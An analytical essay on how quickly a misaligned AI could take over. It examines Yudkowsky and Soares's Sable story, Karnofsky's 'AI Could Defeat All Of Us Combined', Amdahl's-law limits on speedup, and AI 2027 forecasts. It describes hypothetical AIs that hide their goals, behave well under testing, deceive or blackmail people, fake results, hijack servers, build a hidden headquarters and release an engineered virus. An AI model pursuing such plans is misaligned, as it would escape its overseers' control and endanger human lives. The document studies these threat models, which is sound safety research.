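In notes on its video version of the story, AI in Context quotes the book's estimate that a human would need 14,000 years to do the thinking Sable does on the first night. Most of that comes from using 200,000 chips at once. By the book's figures, Sable thinks on each chip about 30 times as fast as a person can read, so a single train of thought advances by about a month overnight. Sable still takes another three years to become a superintelligence.

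Physical waiting takes up only part of those three years. Early on, Sable tries to improve itself but isn't clever enough to redesign its own mind without changing its goals. It becomes a superintelligence only when it understands how its mind works, and a faster thinker might have reached that understanding in a month. The pandemic and the construction of robots go on in the meantime, so the story doesn't imply any particular value of f.

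In the scenario, Sable needs people to run the power stations, chip plants and data centres, so killing everyone at once would be suicidal. It instead wants a disease that lets it choose whom to save. Its virus gives people cancer, and the survivors devote every suitable chip in the world to running a smaller version of Sable, which designs their treatments. The shortage of workers also ends all resistance to automation, and factories start making androids.

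The molecular machines arrive only after all this, when the surviving humans already depend on Sable for their medicine and much of their workforce. The machines may double every hour, which would take them from a picogram to a thousand tonnes in just under three days. But if the molecular factories took ten years instead of a week, Sable would probably still take over, provided its androids and power stations lasted that long. Fast nanotechnology matters mainly for what Sable does to the planet afterwards.

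The robots in the story are harder to believe. The pandemic kills ten per cent of humanity, about 800 million people, while even Denain and Rivière's more ambitious estimate is 10 million humanoids a year, three years after demand takes off. Not all of the dead were workers, and a smaller population needs less work done. Still, unless its factories grew much faster than that, Sable would need humans for most physical work long after the pandemic. Yudkowsky and Soares present the details as illustrations and only the ending as a prediction.

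### Destroying human industry and replacing it

A virus needs almost no industry, because it copies itself in human bodies and its victims carry it around the world. Replacing the work those people did is a far larger task, and Sokolsky divides hostile AIs by whether they have to do it.

An AI that wants to survive needs a supply chain. Even making a pencil takes saws, trucks, railways, graphite from Sri Lanka and rubber from Indonesia. Sokolsky's thirty-year estimate also applies to replacing the people who do such work with robots. An AI that doesn't care about its own survival could try to start a nuclear war or design a virus. Sokolsky replies that people can already do some of these things, and that the others would take decades of trial and error. Whether or not that is right, none of them requires industry to double ten times.

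In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI and robotics, discuss when AI could become "self-sufficient", which Cotra defines as being able to maintain itself and keep growing after every human had died. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years, and his median estimate is fifty years.

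Lee and Cotra disagree mostly about how hard it is to run a physical economy. Lee expects robots to break down too often to be worth using for most tasks. He also suggests that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity could take decades to get the chip plants running again, because so much of what the workers know isn't written down. Cotra replies that companies have every reason to train AIs on that knowledge, and that a more intelligent AI could work out much of the rest by reading and experimenting.

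Another part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, which examines the jobs a self-reproducing robot economy would need, supports Cotra's view on most of the work and Lee's on some of it. It finds that more than half of the tasks either disappear or require no body, while about a third require movement and dexterity. The paper argues that, given an AI as capable as a human remote worker, new factories could run without people fairly easily, but repairing and installing equipment would be much harder to automate.

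If Lee is right, an AI that killed everyone next year would probably destroy itself, because its power would fail or it would run out of working chips before it learned to make more. Cotra is therefore right to treat self-sufficiency as a requirement for human extinction, at least for an AI that wants to outlive us. But an AI could take control without being self-sufficient if it left people alive and told them what to do through earpieces, while watching through head-mounted cameras. Lee thinks this would be possible a decade or more before robots could do everything, though it would take tens of millions of people. Cotra thinks a few thousand people might be enough, alongside millions of robots.

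An AI in that position could spend fifty years building robots, since it would already be in charge. Lee doubts that people would tolerate being ruled by it for that long. If they didn't, the AI would have to keep them obedient the whole time or find a way to build the robots sooner.

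## The case that rests on numbers: "AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined"

An AI that already rules people can wait decades for its robots. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that AIs could reach that position without being any cleverer than people, because there could be so many of them. Karnofsky co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the foundation Open Philanthropy.

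Karnofsky takes Bostrom's "cognitive superpowers" seriously but doesn't think the danger depends on them. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that humans keep building AIs with roughly human abilities and that these AIs work together to overthrow humanity. He leaves the question of why AIs might want to do this for other essays. He uses "defeat" to mean that the AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone.

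His claim is about what such AIs could do if they tried and isn't a forecast. In 2025, after joining the AI company Anthropic, he put roughly even odds on things going well even if humanity stayed reckless, according to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*.

### Three hundred million years of work

Training an AI takes far more computing than running it afterwards. Karnofsky imagines an AI that arrives around 2036 and can do anything a person could do while working remotely from a computer. Drawing on a report by Ajeya Cotra, he assumes that training it takes 10³⁰ operations and that running it takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computing that trained it could therefore run it for

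10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 317 million years.

Karnofsky rounds this to 300 million years. The AI's developer could use the same amount of computing to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. He puts the world's working-age population at about 5 billion, so 317 million copies would equal 6.3% of it. They would outnumber the US armed forces by more than a hundred to one.

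A headcount understates how much work the copies could do, because they don't sleep. If a full-time human worker puts in 2,000 hours a year, 10¹⁶ seconds is about 1.4 billion working years, or 28% of what the working-age population could do in a year.

The number of copies depends only on the ratio between the computing used to train the AI and the computing needed to run it. If running the AI took ten times as much computing, which is the central estimate in Cotra's report, there would be 32 million copies instead. But the report's central estimate for training is higher too, and Karnofsky says using central estimates throughout would give an even larger population.

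José Luis Ricón objects in *Set Sail For Fail?* (2022), an essay on his blog Nintil, that Karnofsky's calculation ignores memory. His example is GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which he says took 34 days to train on 1,024 chips. He calculates that those chips could perform enough operations to run about 125,000 copies at once. But GPT-3 takes up 350 gigabytes of memory and each chip has 32, so only about 90 copies would fit. If memory reduced Karnofsky's population by the same factor, about 230,000 copies would remain, roughly the number of people a very large company employs.

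Ninety is too low a count of workers, though, because one stored copy of a model can carry on many conversations at once. Each conversation needs some extra memory, so the true figure is between 90 and 125,000. Ricón allows for perhaps a hundred times more copies through better engineering, but he doesn't think the number matters much. He thinks a single system with human-level intelligence, great speed, a perfect memory and superior planning would be dangerous enough. Karnofsky can't as easily give that answer, because he doesn't assume such advantages in his argument.

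Several hundred million is only the starting population. Karnofsky expects the AIs to earn money for more computers and to find ways of running more copies on each one. He thinks their numbers could quickly reach billions, and that their "virtual economy" could grow at least as large as the human one.

### From the servers to a headquarters

Karnofsky's appendix describes how the AIs might use their numbers to gain power. In the version he considers more likely, people give them most of the access they need. Companies run huge numbers of AIs because it is profitable, and over time the AIs help to make high-level business decisions and operate cars, robots and perhaps military drones. They mostly behave well while they wait for a chance to act together. A few AIs get caught causing trouble, but people don't give up on the technology.

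The AIs' weakness is that people could attack or switch off the few places that house most of the servers. The AIs therefore need what Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters", a property where they can safely run servers and factories. They might persuade, deceive or blackmail people into renting servers and buying land for them, so that the headquarters officially belongs to humans. Or they might exploit security holes in a company's systems and fake their results, so that the company believes its AIs are making money while they work for themselves. If they already operate enough military equipment, they could defend some territory openly or make a deal with a government.

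From the headquarters, the AIs earn more money, buy more computers and build more factories. They develop weapons, break into other people's systems and help manufacture robots with back doors. The authorities might notice that something is wrong but hesitate to attack, as they would with many small countries. Once the headquarters is strong enough, AIs everywhere else join in. People can shut down the AIs they catch, but then struggle to use their own servers and robots.

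Karnofsky also considers what happens if people are cautious and run very few human-level AIs. The world would still be full of computers that could run more of them, which the researcher Carl Shulman describes as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks." A single AI could break into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, and it could also recruit some human allies and earn money by trading. To outsiders, the operation might look like a group of people renting computers for a finance business.

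This AI would start with enough computing power for only about 290 copies. Ricón's 1,024 chips perform about 2.9 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, and each copy needs 10¹⁴ by Karnofsky's figure. A million copies would need about 3.5 million such chips, although newer chips are much faster. The AI would have to stay hidden while it gathered chips, whereas AIs that people employ openly only have to hide their goals.

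### An argument without a schedule

Karnofsky doesn't say how long any of this would take. He writes that it is "hard to say how quickly" the AIs could develop new technologies or make money, though he thinks they might well amass huge resources fast. Without a duration or a baseline, there is no way to work out f.

The argument doesn't need a high f, because it doesn't rely on faster thinking. If the AIs think at human speed, s is 1, and Amdahl's formula gives T = T₀ whatever the value of f. Any time the AIs save has to come from more workers or better access to money and equipment.

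The AIs also don't have to save much time, because people build much of what they need. A company that wants robots in its warehouses will pay for the factory and wait for the permits and parts. Lead times that would ruin a one-week plan matter little here, because the AIs can do their ordinary jobs until the robots arrive.

In an interview published as *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), Karnofsky pictured "months or years" between AIs nearly as capable as humans and very powerful ones that advanced science extremely fast. He expected experiments and construction to slow some kinds of research much more than others, and he called his view somewhat more moderate than Yudkowsky's.

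How worried he is still depends a lot on speed. He said that if AIs spent a decade slightly below human ability, a decade at about human level and a decade slightly above it, he wouldn't "really be that worried", because people could adapt. He was talking about how fast AIs improve, not how fast they can build things. But if it took ten years to build enough robots, people would also have ten years to get used to AIs at human level, unless the AIs became far more capable in the meantime.

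### How much work can 300 million copies share?

Suppose a weapons project needs 100,000 people for three years. Karnofsky's initial population could supply that much labour in about two hours, but it couldn't finish the project that fast, because some tasks can't start until others are done.

The economist Phil Trammell examines this limit in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). A factory that doubles its workers and machines can make twice as many robots, but when a laboratory doubles its researchers, the new ones may only repeat what the others have done, and a second copy of a blueprint is worth almost nothing. Trammell argues that however many engineers were sent to improve a robot factory, they wouldn't double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would probably need several rounds of finding, making and testing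 improvements.

Trammell argues that progress depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or "parallelization technology", his term for the means of dividing and recombining their work. An accurate simulator of the production line would be an example, since engineers could use it to test many changes at once. He says the models economists use to study automated research leave out this limit.

The limit also affects how fast the population could grow. In the 2023 interview, Karnofsky described a loop in which AIs make AIs twice as efficient, so the same computers can run twice as many, which then double the efficiency again. Trammell thinks this loop accelerates without bound if parallelization technology keeps up with the growing number of researchers. If that technology improves more slowly, the acceleration may be weaker, or research may settle at a higher but steady rate of growth.

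Trammell suggests testing this by giving larger and larger groups of AIs the same problem. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, using up to 100 agents, all running the same fairly small AI model, on 12 tasks that included writing fast software and formalising a mathematical proof. Each agent had 12 hours, a program scored every attempt, and only the best score counted. Fifty agents working separately achieved 81% to 100% of the improvement that a hundred did.

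With shared notes, ten teams of ten scored 27% higher on average than a hundred separate agents, and they raised the best score on the mathematical task from 19 to 55 out of 100. But a single team of a hundred did worse than ten teams of ten on all four tasks where the researchers tried it. It also did worse than a single team of 64.

Wang and colleagues explain the benefit of extra attempts with a simple model. If independent attempts have an average score μ and a spread σ, the best of N attempts will score about

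μ + σ√(2 ln N)

The square root is about 3.0 for a hundred attempts and 6.2 for 300 million. So if every copy worked on the same problem, going from a hundred copies to 300 million would only about double the gain from multiple attempts. The model assumes that scores follow a bell curve, which was only roughly true on some of the tasks, and nobody has tested it on anything like 300 million agents.

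Other experiments suggest that the kind of task matters more than the number of agents. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), groups of agents did 9.2% better than a single agent at navigating websites, but 39% to 70% worse on planning tasks, where each step constrains the next. The groups had no more total computing power than the single agent, so these results don't show what happens when someone adds both copies and computers.

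Even when somebody pays for more computing, the gain can be small. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) found that letting an AI delegate work to helpers while building software raised the share of tests it passed by only 1 to 5 percentage points, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. On one hard task, the helpers raised its score from 47% to 77%, but the AI reached 75% without them when a single sentence told it to study the original program first.

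The feedback loop depends on copies being able to do AI research together, and a little evidence suggests this may be difficult too. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), running four agents in parallel improved the results on three of four tasks, but not on the one that involved research on training AIs. This is very weak evidence about how millions of copies would perform, because it comes from four agents on one task.

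Copies of an AI have advantages that human teams lack. A new copy can start with everything the original knows, while a new employee may need months to learn a job. Trammell expects a large one-time jump in how many researchers can usefully work together when machines replace humans. The AIs would share code and results easily, and they presumably wouldn't leave to start rival companies. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) adds that a developer can install more computers much faster than a university can train more scientists.

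Copies that share the same knowledge also share the same blind spots. Trammell suggests that Einstein and Niels Bohr, who thought differently, may have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred copies of Einstein would have. Developers could make the copies think less alike, but the copies would then find it somewhat harder to coordinate.

Even so, much of Karnofsky's plan can be divided among many AIs working at once. Persuading ten thousand people takes ten thousand conversations, but most of them can happen at the same time. AIs can also search software for security holes and operate robots in parallel, and they can run physical experiments side by side if there is enough equipment. *ENPIRE* (2026) reports that when more AI agents each had a robot and shared what worked, they needed much less time to find a reliable way of doing a task.

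Inventing a new weapon is harder to split among many copies, because it takes successive rounds of physical work that depend on each other, and these take as long for 300 million copies as for a thousand. The AIs could avoid most of this delay by using weapons and robots that already exist. A limit on how much copies can speed up research by sharing it therefore weakens the claim that the AIs would advance technology very quickly more than the claim that they could overpower people with existing weapons and robots.

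### Would anyone notice in time?

Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doubts that they would be enough. He points out that people in revolutions and civil wars go from not fighting to fighting quite suddenly, when they see an opportunity to act together and win. Until then, they mostly avoid isolated attacks that are bound to fail.

The analogy explains how AIs that had behaved well for years could all turn hostile in a day, but it is less convincing about the preparations. A crowd can storm a palace without building anything first, while the AIs need land, money, factories and human allies, and acquiring any of these might attract attention. Many governments have also discovered plots and stopped them.

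Good behaviour in tests wouldn't prove much, because an AI that wants to take over may behave perfectly while it has no chance of succeeding and differently once millions of copies are running in the world. Karnofsky calls this the King Lear problem, after the Shakespeare play in which Lear divides his kingdom between the two daughters who flatter him, and they turn on him once they have power.

AI developers have options that Lear lacked. They can run an AI thousands of times and stage fake opportunities for it to seize power. If one copy tries, they have reason to distrust every other copy. This works only as long as the AI can't tell the staged opportunities from real ones.

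People would also have to agree on what counts as a warning. In the comments on *Contra EY*, one person asked what unmistakable sign would show that an AI could take over within a year. Another couldn't think of one. Their best suggestion was an AI that secretly occupied a major computing centre for some days before anyone caught it, and even that seemed to them like one piece of evidence among others. Karnofsky similarly expects that people could see a headquarters gathering resources and still not know how serious the threat was.

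Slow work isn't suspicious in itself. Ricón accepts Kevin Kelly's point that an AI would need experiments, but he can imagine it running them "in relative secrecy until it's too late". The AI would get money online, invent a human identity with faked video, lease laboratories and hire staff who wouldn't need to know who employed them. Nobody would be surprised if a new biotechnology company took three years to produce anything.

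### If the physical steps take ten years

A plan is much harder to keep secret if it takes longer. The table shows the chance that a plan is still secret after various periods, if the risk of discovery is the same every month.

| Risk of discovery each month | Still secret after a week | After one year | After ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Almost certain | 99% | 89% |
| 1% | 99.8% | 89% | 30% |
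| 5% | 98.8% | 54% | 0.2% |

The AIs have an even chance of lasting one year if the monthly risk is about 5.6%, but to have the same chance of lasting ten years, they have to keep it below 0.6%. The real risk would change over time, rising with every new ally or building and perhaps falling if companies let AIs do more of the monitoring.

Developers also keep replacing their AIs with newer ones. A one-year plan might need only one generation of AIs, but a ten-year plan needs several with roughly the same goals. The AIs that started the plan would have to pass on their goals, avoid being retired, or rely on later AIs also being hostile.

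A takeover plan that took ten years would be hardest for a lone AI in a world with few others. It would have to hide its existence the whole time, and people could shut down its rented servers without losing anything they depended on. They could also spend those years improving computer security, the most important defence in this case.

In a world full of AIs, delay could help them. If the number of robots doubles every year, there would be about a thousand times as many after ten years, owned by people but operated by AIs. Waiting would make the plot more likely to be discovered, but the AIs might no longer need surprise, because by then people might be unable to switch off the AIs without stopping their own food deliveries and power stations.

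People could use the ten years too. Karnofsky said in a 2023 interview that if the AIs were willing to help, they might do the equivalent of thousands of years of AI safety research in a few months. In his 2022 argument he rules this out by assuming that the AIs side with each other against humans, but in the interview he allowed that near-human AIs might coordinate poorly and cooperate with people instead. Whether the AIs would cooperate with each other is probably the most important uncertainty in the argument. Three hundred million AIs would be much less of a threat if they couldn't trust each other, and ten years gives people more chances to win some of them over.

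Sokolsky rejects a fast takeover but ends up close to Karnofsky's scenario of a world full of AIs. *Contra EY* puts the delay at thirty years or more but concedes that Yudkowsky's predictions "will likely come true" in the long term. Sokolsky hopes people might save themselves by managing an AI's dealings with the physical world more carefully. They would have to keep that up for decades, while companies profited from handing more and more of those dealings over to AIs.

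## Forecasts that put a figure on the speedup

Yudkowsky's week and Sokolsky's thirty years are both total durations, so calculating f from them requires guessing how long humans would have needed. Some forecasters instead state how many times faster things would go. Their figures don't require that guess, because a speedup of M makes T/T₀ in the earlier formula for f equal to 1/M, whatever the baseline. For example, a tenfold speedup requires an f of at least 0.9.

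### A century of biology in ten years

The best-known figure for the speedup comes from *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), in which Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicts that powerful AI could produce the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. He pictures a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works at 10 to 100 times human speed. The essay is about what could go well, but his later essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) uses the same definition for the AI that makes him worry about civilisation.

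Amodei rejects two extreme views. The first is that superior intelligence would transform the world in seconds or days. He answers that building hardware and running biological experiments take time, and that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust". The second is that data and social factors already limit progress so much that more intelligence would add very little. He finds this just as implausible, because he can think of hundreds of problems that a large group of very clever people would solve much faster. Yudkowsky's one-week timetable is close to the first view, and Sokolsky's thirty years, with its implied f of zero, is close to the second.

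Amodei suggests asking how much extra intelligence helps with a given task, as an economist asks how much an extra worker helps. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. He names five things that can limit progress even when intelligence is plentiful: the speed of the outside world, lack of data, the complexity of the system under study, human constraints such as regulation, and the laws of physics. In biology, growing cells can take days or weeks, animal experiments take months, and experiments on people often take years. The data are also noisy, and it is hard to change one part of human metabolism without disturbing the rest.

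Amodei expects these limits to matter most at the start, and he treats only the laws of physics as absolute. A clever enough AI might, for instance, learn from cells in a dish what now requires live animals. So on his view, f rises over time as the AI replaces slow methods with faster ones.

### Why ten times and not a hundred

Amodei's estimate depends on a small number of discoveries, roughly one a year, which he thinks drive more than half of all progress in biology. Most are new ways to measure or alter living things, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. He argues that cleverer researchers could make these discoveries at least ten times as often, because the same few people tend to make them, which suggests skill rather than luck, and because many could have been made years earlier. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but nobody realised for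 another 25 years that it could edit genes in general.

The CRISPR example is good evidence that some of biology's slowness comes from a shortage of ideas, although Amodei chose it with hindsight. The argument from scientists' repeated success is weaker, because a scientist who has made one great discovery also gets more money and better equipment for the next.

If minds that work 100 times faster than ours bring a tenfold gain, f is 0.9/0.99, or about 0.91. Fifty years of biology would then take five years, about four and a half of them spent waiting. At 10 times human speed, the bottom of Amodei's range, a tenfold gain would require an f of one, with no waiting. Most of his argument is about having more and better researchers, many of whom could work on separate discoveries at once, so 0.91 only roughly represents his view.

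Amodei says he is open to the idea of a thousand years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical of a hundred years in one. A thousand years in ten and a hundred years in one are both hundredfold speedups, so they would be equally hard if f were fixed. But Amodei has a fixed delay in mind. Some experiments and instruments take a certain time and need a certain number of repetitions, though much other work can happen alongside them. If the steps that must happen in sequence take five years, f is 0.9 for fifty years of progress, 0.95 for a hundred and 0.995 for a thousand, but none of the three can finish in under five years.

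Amodei is forecasting progress across all of biology, including the treatments it leads to. A takeover needs one or two particular results, so the plan might not need that much biology. If it did, a delay of years would rule out a takeover within a week.

### A drug that AI found and patients have to test

Drug trials are an example of work that remains when thinking gets faster. Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. 金融界's *AI制药“快”与“慢”成行业焦点，英矽智能Rentosertib完成III期临床首例患者入组给药* (2026) describes it as the first drug with both an AI-discovered biological target and an AI-designed molecule to reach a Phase 3 trial, usually the last big test before approval. Its developer, Insilico Medicine (2026), announced the trial's first dose on 9 September.

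The Phase III trial of Rentosertib will recruit 320 people at 47 centres in China and last 52 weeks, according to 金融界's *英矽智能候选药Rentosertib针对特发性肺纤维化的III期试验完成首例患者入组及给药* (2026). Its main measure is how fast patients' lung capacity declines over the year. If approval comes three to four years after the first dose, an AI that cut recruitment, regulatory review and everything else except the year of treatment to no time at all would make the process only three to four times faster, so f for this stage is at most 0.67 to 0.75. The true figure is lower, because faster thinking doesn't make patients volunteer sooner.

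Amodei thinks trials are slow in large part because the drugs being tested barely work. Researchers need a large study to tell a small benefit from chance. The number of patients required falls roughly with the square of the effect, so if a drug worked twice as well, a trial might need about 80 patients instead of 320. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months, and Amodei believes two months would have been enough. He allows about a year per drug from start to finish and expects to need a few tries. In the rentosertib trial, treatment alone would take that whole year, although a much stronger drug might show its effect sooner.

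Current AI is also much better at the early stages of drug development than at the later ones. 金融界 reports that several experts at a September forum said pressure on laboratory testing and clinical research grows as AI produces more candidate molecules. More than 90% of the drugs that enter clinical trials still fail.

An AI that wants to harm people doesn't need a regulator's approval, so this applies to a takeover only if the plan depends on how human bodies respond over a long time. Sable's virus is an example, because Sable would have to make it cause the intended disease without a year-long trial to test it.

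### A century of AI research in one year

*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, applies much larger speedups to AI research. In the scenario, an AI company automates programming and then research, and its AIs design ever better successors. The scenario's "progress multiplier" is how many times faster AI research goes than it would with human researchers alone.

*AI 2027* first estimates how long people would need to get from each milestone to the next without AI help, then divides that time by the multiplier. The human times in the table are the median estimates that Steve Newman collects in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*. The last two columns are calculated from these medians. One holds the multiplier fixed throughout each stage, and the other lets it rise steadily to the next milestone's level, which is 2,000 for superintelligence.

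| Stage | Time for humans | Multiplier at the start | Smallest f | Time with a fixed multiplier | Time with a rising multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 3.4 years | 5 | 0.8 | 8 months | 4 months |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 | 0.96 | 9 months | 3.5 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 | 0.996 | 4.5 months | 2 months |

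The three stages would take people about 117 years. With rising speed multipliers, they would take about nine and a half months, which fits a scenario that goes from automated programming to superintelligence during 2027. Eli Lifland, a co-author, gave only a 20% chance of progress at least that fast.

The final stage leaves the least time for work that doesn't speed up, such as long training runs. Of the work that would have taken people 95 years, everything that doesn't speed up has to fit into two to four and a half months.

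Faster thinking alone can't produce these multipliers. Greenblatt describes the AIs as running at about 100 times human speed by the time research goes 1,000 times faster. At that thinking speed, even a multiplier of 250 would require an f of 1.006, which is impossible because f can't exceed 1. The rest of the speedup has to come from having more researchers, or from researchers who choose better experiments.

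Choosing better experiments is important to the forecast. Kokotajlo and colleagues consider an AI that chooses experiments brilliantly but carries them out no faster than people do. If carrying them out takes half of the researchers' time, Amdahl's law seems to limit the gain to a factor of two. They reply that well-chosen experiments could still more than double the rate of progress, because the researchers would need fewer of them. In this case, the AI gains by changing the plan.

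The size of the speedup is uncertain. AI experiments run on chips, whose supply grows slowly compared with the pace of the *AI 2027* scenario. Greenblatt estimates that a typical employee of an AI company gets a tenth as much out of a given amount of computing as the best employee does. He extends that gap beyond the human range and thinks AIs might make each experiment more than a hundred times as useful. He calls the extrapolation reasonable but admits it looks aggressive, and he suspects that the multipliers in *AI 2027* are too high.

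### Two and a half years of building robots

In *AI 2027*, taking over the world takes the AIs longer than reaching superintelligence. In the website's summary, they become superintelligent by the end of 2027. In one of the scenario's two endings, where the companies race ahead, the AIs then spend 2028 and 2029 building a robot economy, with help from governments that set aside special economic zones for it. The AIs kill nearly everyone in mid-2030, about two and a half years after becoming superintelligent.

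Scott Alexander, another co-author, gives similar dates in *Introducing AI 2027* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. In that post, superintelligence arrives by early 2028, AIs automate most of the economy by about 2029, and a misaligned AI could turn against people as early as 2030, once it can survive without them.

In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander explains the gap by distinguishing bottlenecks to AI progress, such as a shortage of computing power, from bottlenecks to automation, such as regulations and the time it takes to build a factory. Anyone who takes both seriously would expect a long, slow cycle. But in the scenario, the AIs improve mainly through better software, which they can use immediately on existing computers, so slow factory construction delays the robots but not superintelligence.

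One commenter on Newman's essay doubted that software could get so far ahead of hardware, because technicians have to lay cables, replace broken parts and find enough electricity. Some parts, the commenter wrote, take longer to arrive than the whole scenario lasts. The commenter also said that hardware trouble had stretched one OpenAI training run from a planned month or two to about a year. AIs that use only existing data centres would avoid construction delays but would still have to deal with breakdowns.

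The robot stage has no stated human baseline, so f can't be calculated for it. If people would have needed 25 years to build the same robot economy, f is at least 0.9, and if they would have needed ten, at least 0.75. Both figures are far below the 0.996 that the last stage of the research requires. They also assume that the AIs act as soon as they can, but the AIs may not, because people are helping them and they have little reason to hurry.

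The takeover would still succeed if the robots took five years instead of two and a half, as long as people kept cooperating. But whether superintelligence arrives within a year depends heavily on how much of AI research can speed up.

### What if one per cent of the work stays slow?

Newman objects that speedups in the thousands are possible at that research stage only if nearly every detail of the process gets faster. He calls this "pricing to perfection" and notes that engineers are often limited by Amdahl's law even when they try to double a system's speed.

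Newman gives the example of 200 activities that go into AI research, each making up at least 0.1% of the work. Suppose AI becomes vastly better than people at 150 of them and moderately better at another 40, but is little or no help with the last ten. Those ten make up at least 1% of the work, so research can go at most 100 times faster. For a multiplier of 250, at most 0.4% of the work can stay at its current speed. For a multiplier of 2,000, the limit is 0.05%, which is half the minimum share of a single activity in Newman's example.

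Newman thinks some activities will be hard to speed up because AI research involves much more than running experiments. People also collect data, design tests and look after training runs, and developing an AI to be good at medicine or law may require help from experts in those fields. He accepts that AI already speeds up some tasks enormously, but doubts that it will soon do the same for all of them.

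One reader wondered whether Amdahl's law might instead support a large speedup. If AI research would take people a century, the reason may be that they are especially bad at some part of it, and AI might be good at that part. The reader imagined 200 tasks done in parallel, of which 199 take people a year each and one takes them 100 years. An AI that is half as fast as people at some of the short tasks but 100 times faster at the long one would finish in two years.

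Newman answered that the example only works if a single task is the bottleneck for nearly all of human AI research, and asked which task that was, but nobody named one. The example doesn't contradict Amdahl's law, because if one task takes up the whole critical path and AI is very good at it, f is close to one. It does illustrate that the tasks people find slow may differ from the tasks that would slow an AI down.

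Another reader, who had offered the analogy with evolution and flying machines, thought AIs could get around their weak points by trying something else, as even evolution does. The reader suggested that they might make their discoveries on very small models, which train quickly, and need only one or two large training runs to apply the results. Newman replied that this could improve some aspects of AI while leaving others behind, and that better algorithms alone wouldn't speed up overall progress by very large factors. The reader conceded that there was a big chance of things taking a long time. Even on the reader's plan, two successive three-month training runs would take half a year, most of the time the scenario allows.

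### What Newman withdrew

In the most damaging reply, Greenblatt pointed out that the milestones in *AI 2027* already account for the weakest skill. By definition, a superhuman AI researcher must be able to replace the best human researchers at whatever would otherwise be the bottleneck, so it can't be useless at ten of Newman's activities. And because it works about 30 times faster, the limit would rise from 100 to 3,000 even if it were only as good as people at those ten.

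In *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"* (2025), Newman accepts that he misread the milestones and says he should withdraw his claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress once AI had reached them. He had taken "AI researcher" to mean an AI that does what people with that job title do.

The correction moves the disagreement to an earlier stage, the building of a superhuman AI researcher. People have to do this without the researcher's help, and if it has to be excellent at almost everything, Newman thinks building it might take longer than he had assumed. He still finds the highest multipliers hard to believe, since even a very minor problem that the AIs couldn't work around would rule out a speedup of 2,000, but he acknowledges that his intuition may be wrong.

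One commenter on the follow-up tried to change that intuition by asking Newman to imagine an AI company with the usual amount of computing but only 300 researchers, all mediocre and working at a hundredth of normal speed. The commenter argued that this company would surely fall far behind, and that if worse and slower researchers can hold a company back that much, better and faster ones should speed it up by a similar amount. Newman replied that the work might involve activities other than thinking about algorithms, writing code and analysing data.

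The thought experiment is a good argument that researchers matter, but speeding them up may not help as much as slowing them down hurts. A company that slows its researchers a hundredfold will eventually fall behind because thinking becomes the bottleneck. Speeding them up helps only until something else becomes the bottleneck. If a project's time is split evenly between thinking and waiting for chips, slowing the thinking a hundredfold makes the project take about 50 times as long, while speeding it up a hundredfold makes the project only about twice as fast.

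Greenblatt's reply is also limited, because it settles only which tasks the AIs can do. An AI that is better than people at everything still has to wait for a training run to finish, and Greenblatt agrees that shortages of computing could be very important. He expects automation to reach every kind of work at about the same time, but he explicitly leaves vision and physical tasks out of that claim.

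### Where the forecasts stand in late 2026

Progress was at first slower than the AI 2027 scenario predicted. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, and they raised the figure to about 75% in July. They calculated that at 65%, the jump from automated programming to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029.

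Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, changed their minds in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), they all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. By their definition, AI reaches that level when a company would rather keep its AIs and lose all its human researchers than have the world's best researchers and no AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

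Their main evidence is a study of Anthropic by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR spent 11 weeks looking at internal data and interviewing staff, according to 新智元's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). METR found that an index combining the scores of Anthropic's models on many tests had risen by about 29 points a year since October 2025, 1.9 times the earlier rate of 15. Under different assumptions about how hard the tests were, the factor ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

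METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the extra speed by October 2026. Since 80% of 0.9 is 0.72, AI research would be about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help, and Lifland and colleagues use this figure. In August, their most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November. The 1.7 figure puts AI's contribution five months ahead of the scenario, even though the wider set of predictions was behind schedule in July.

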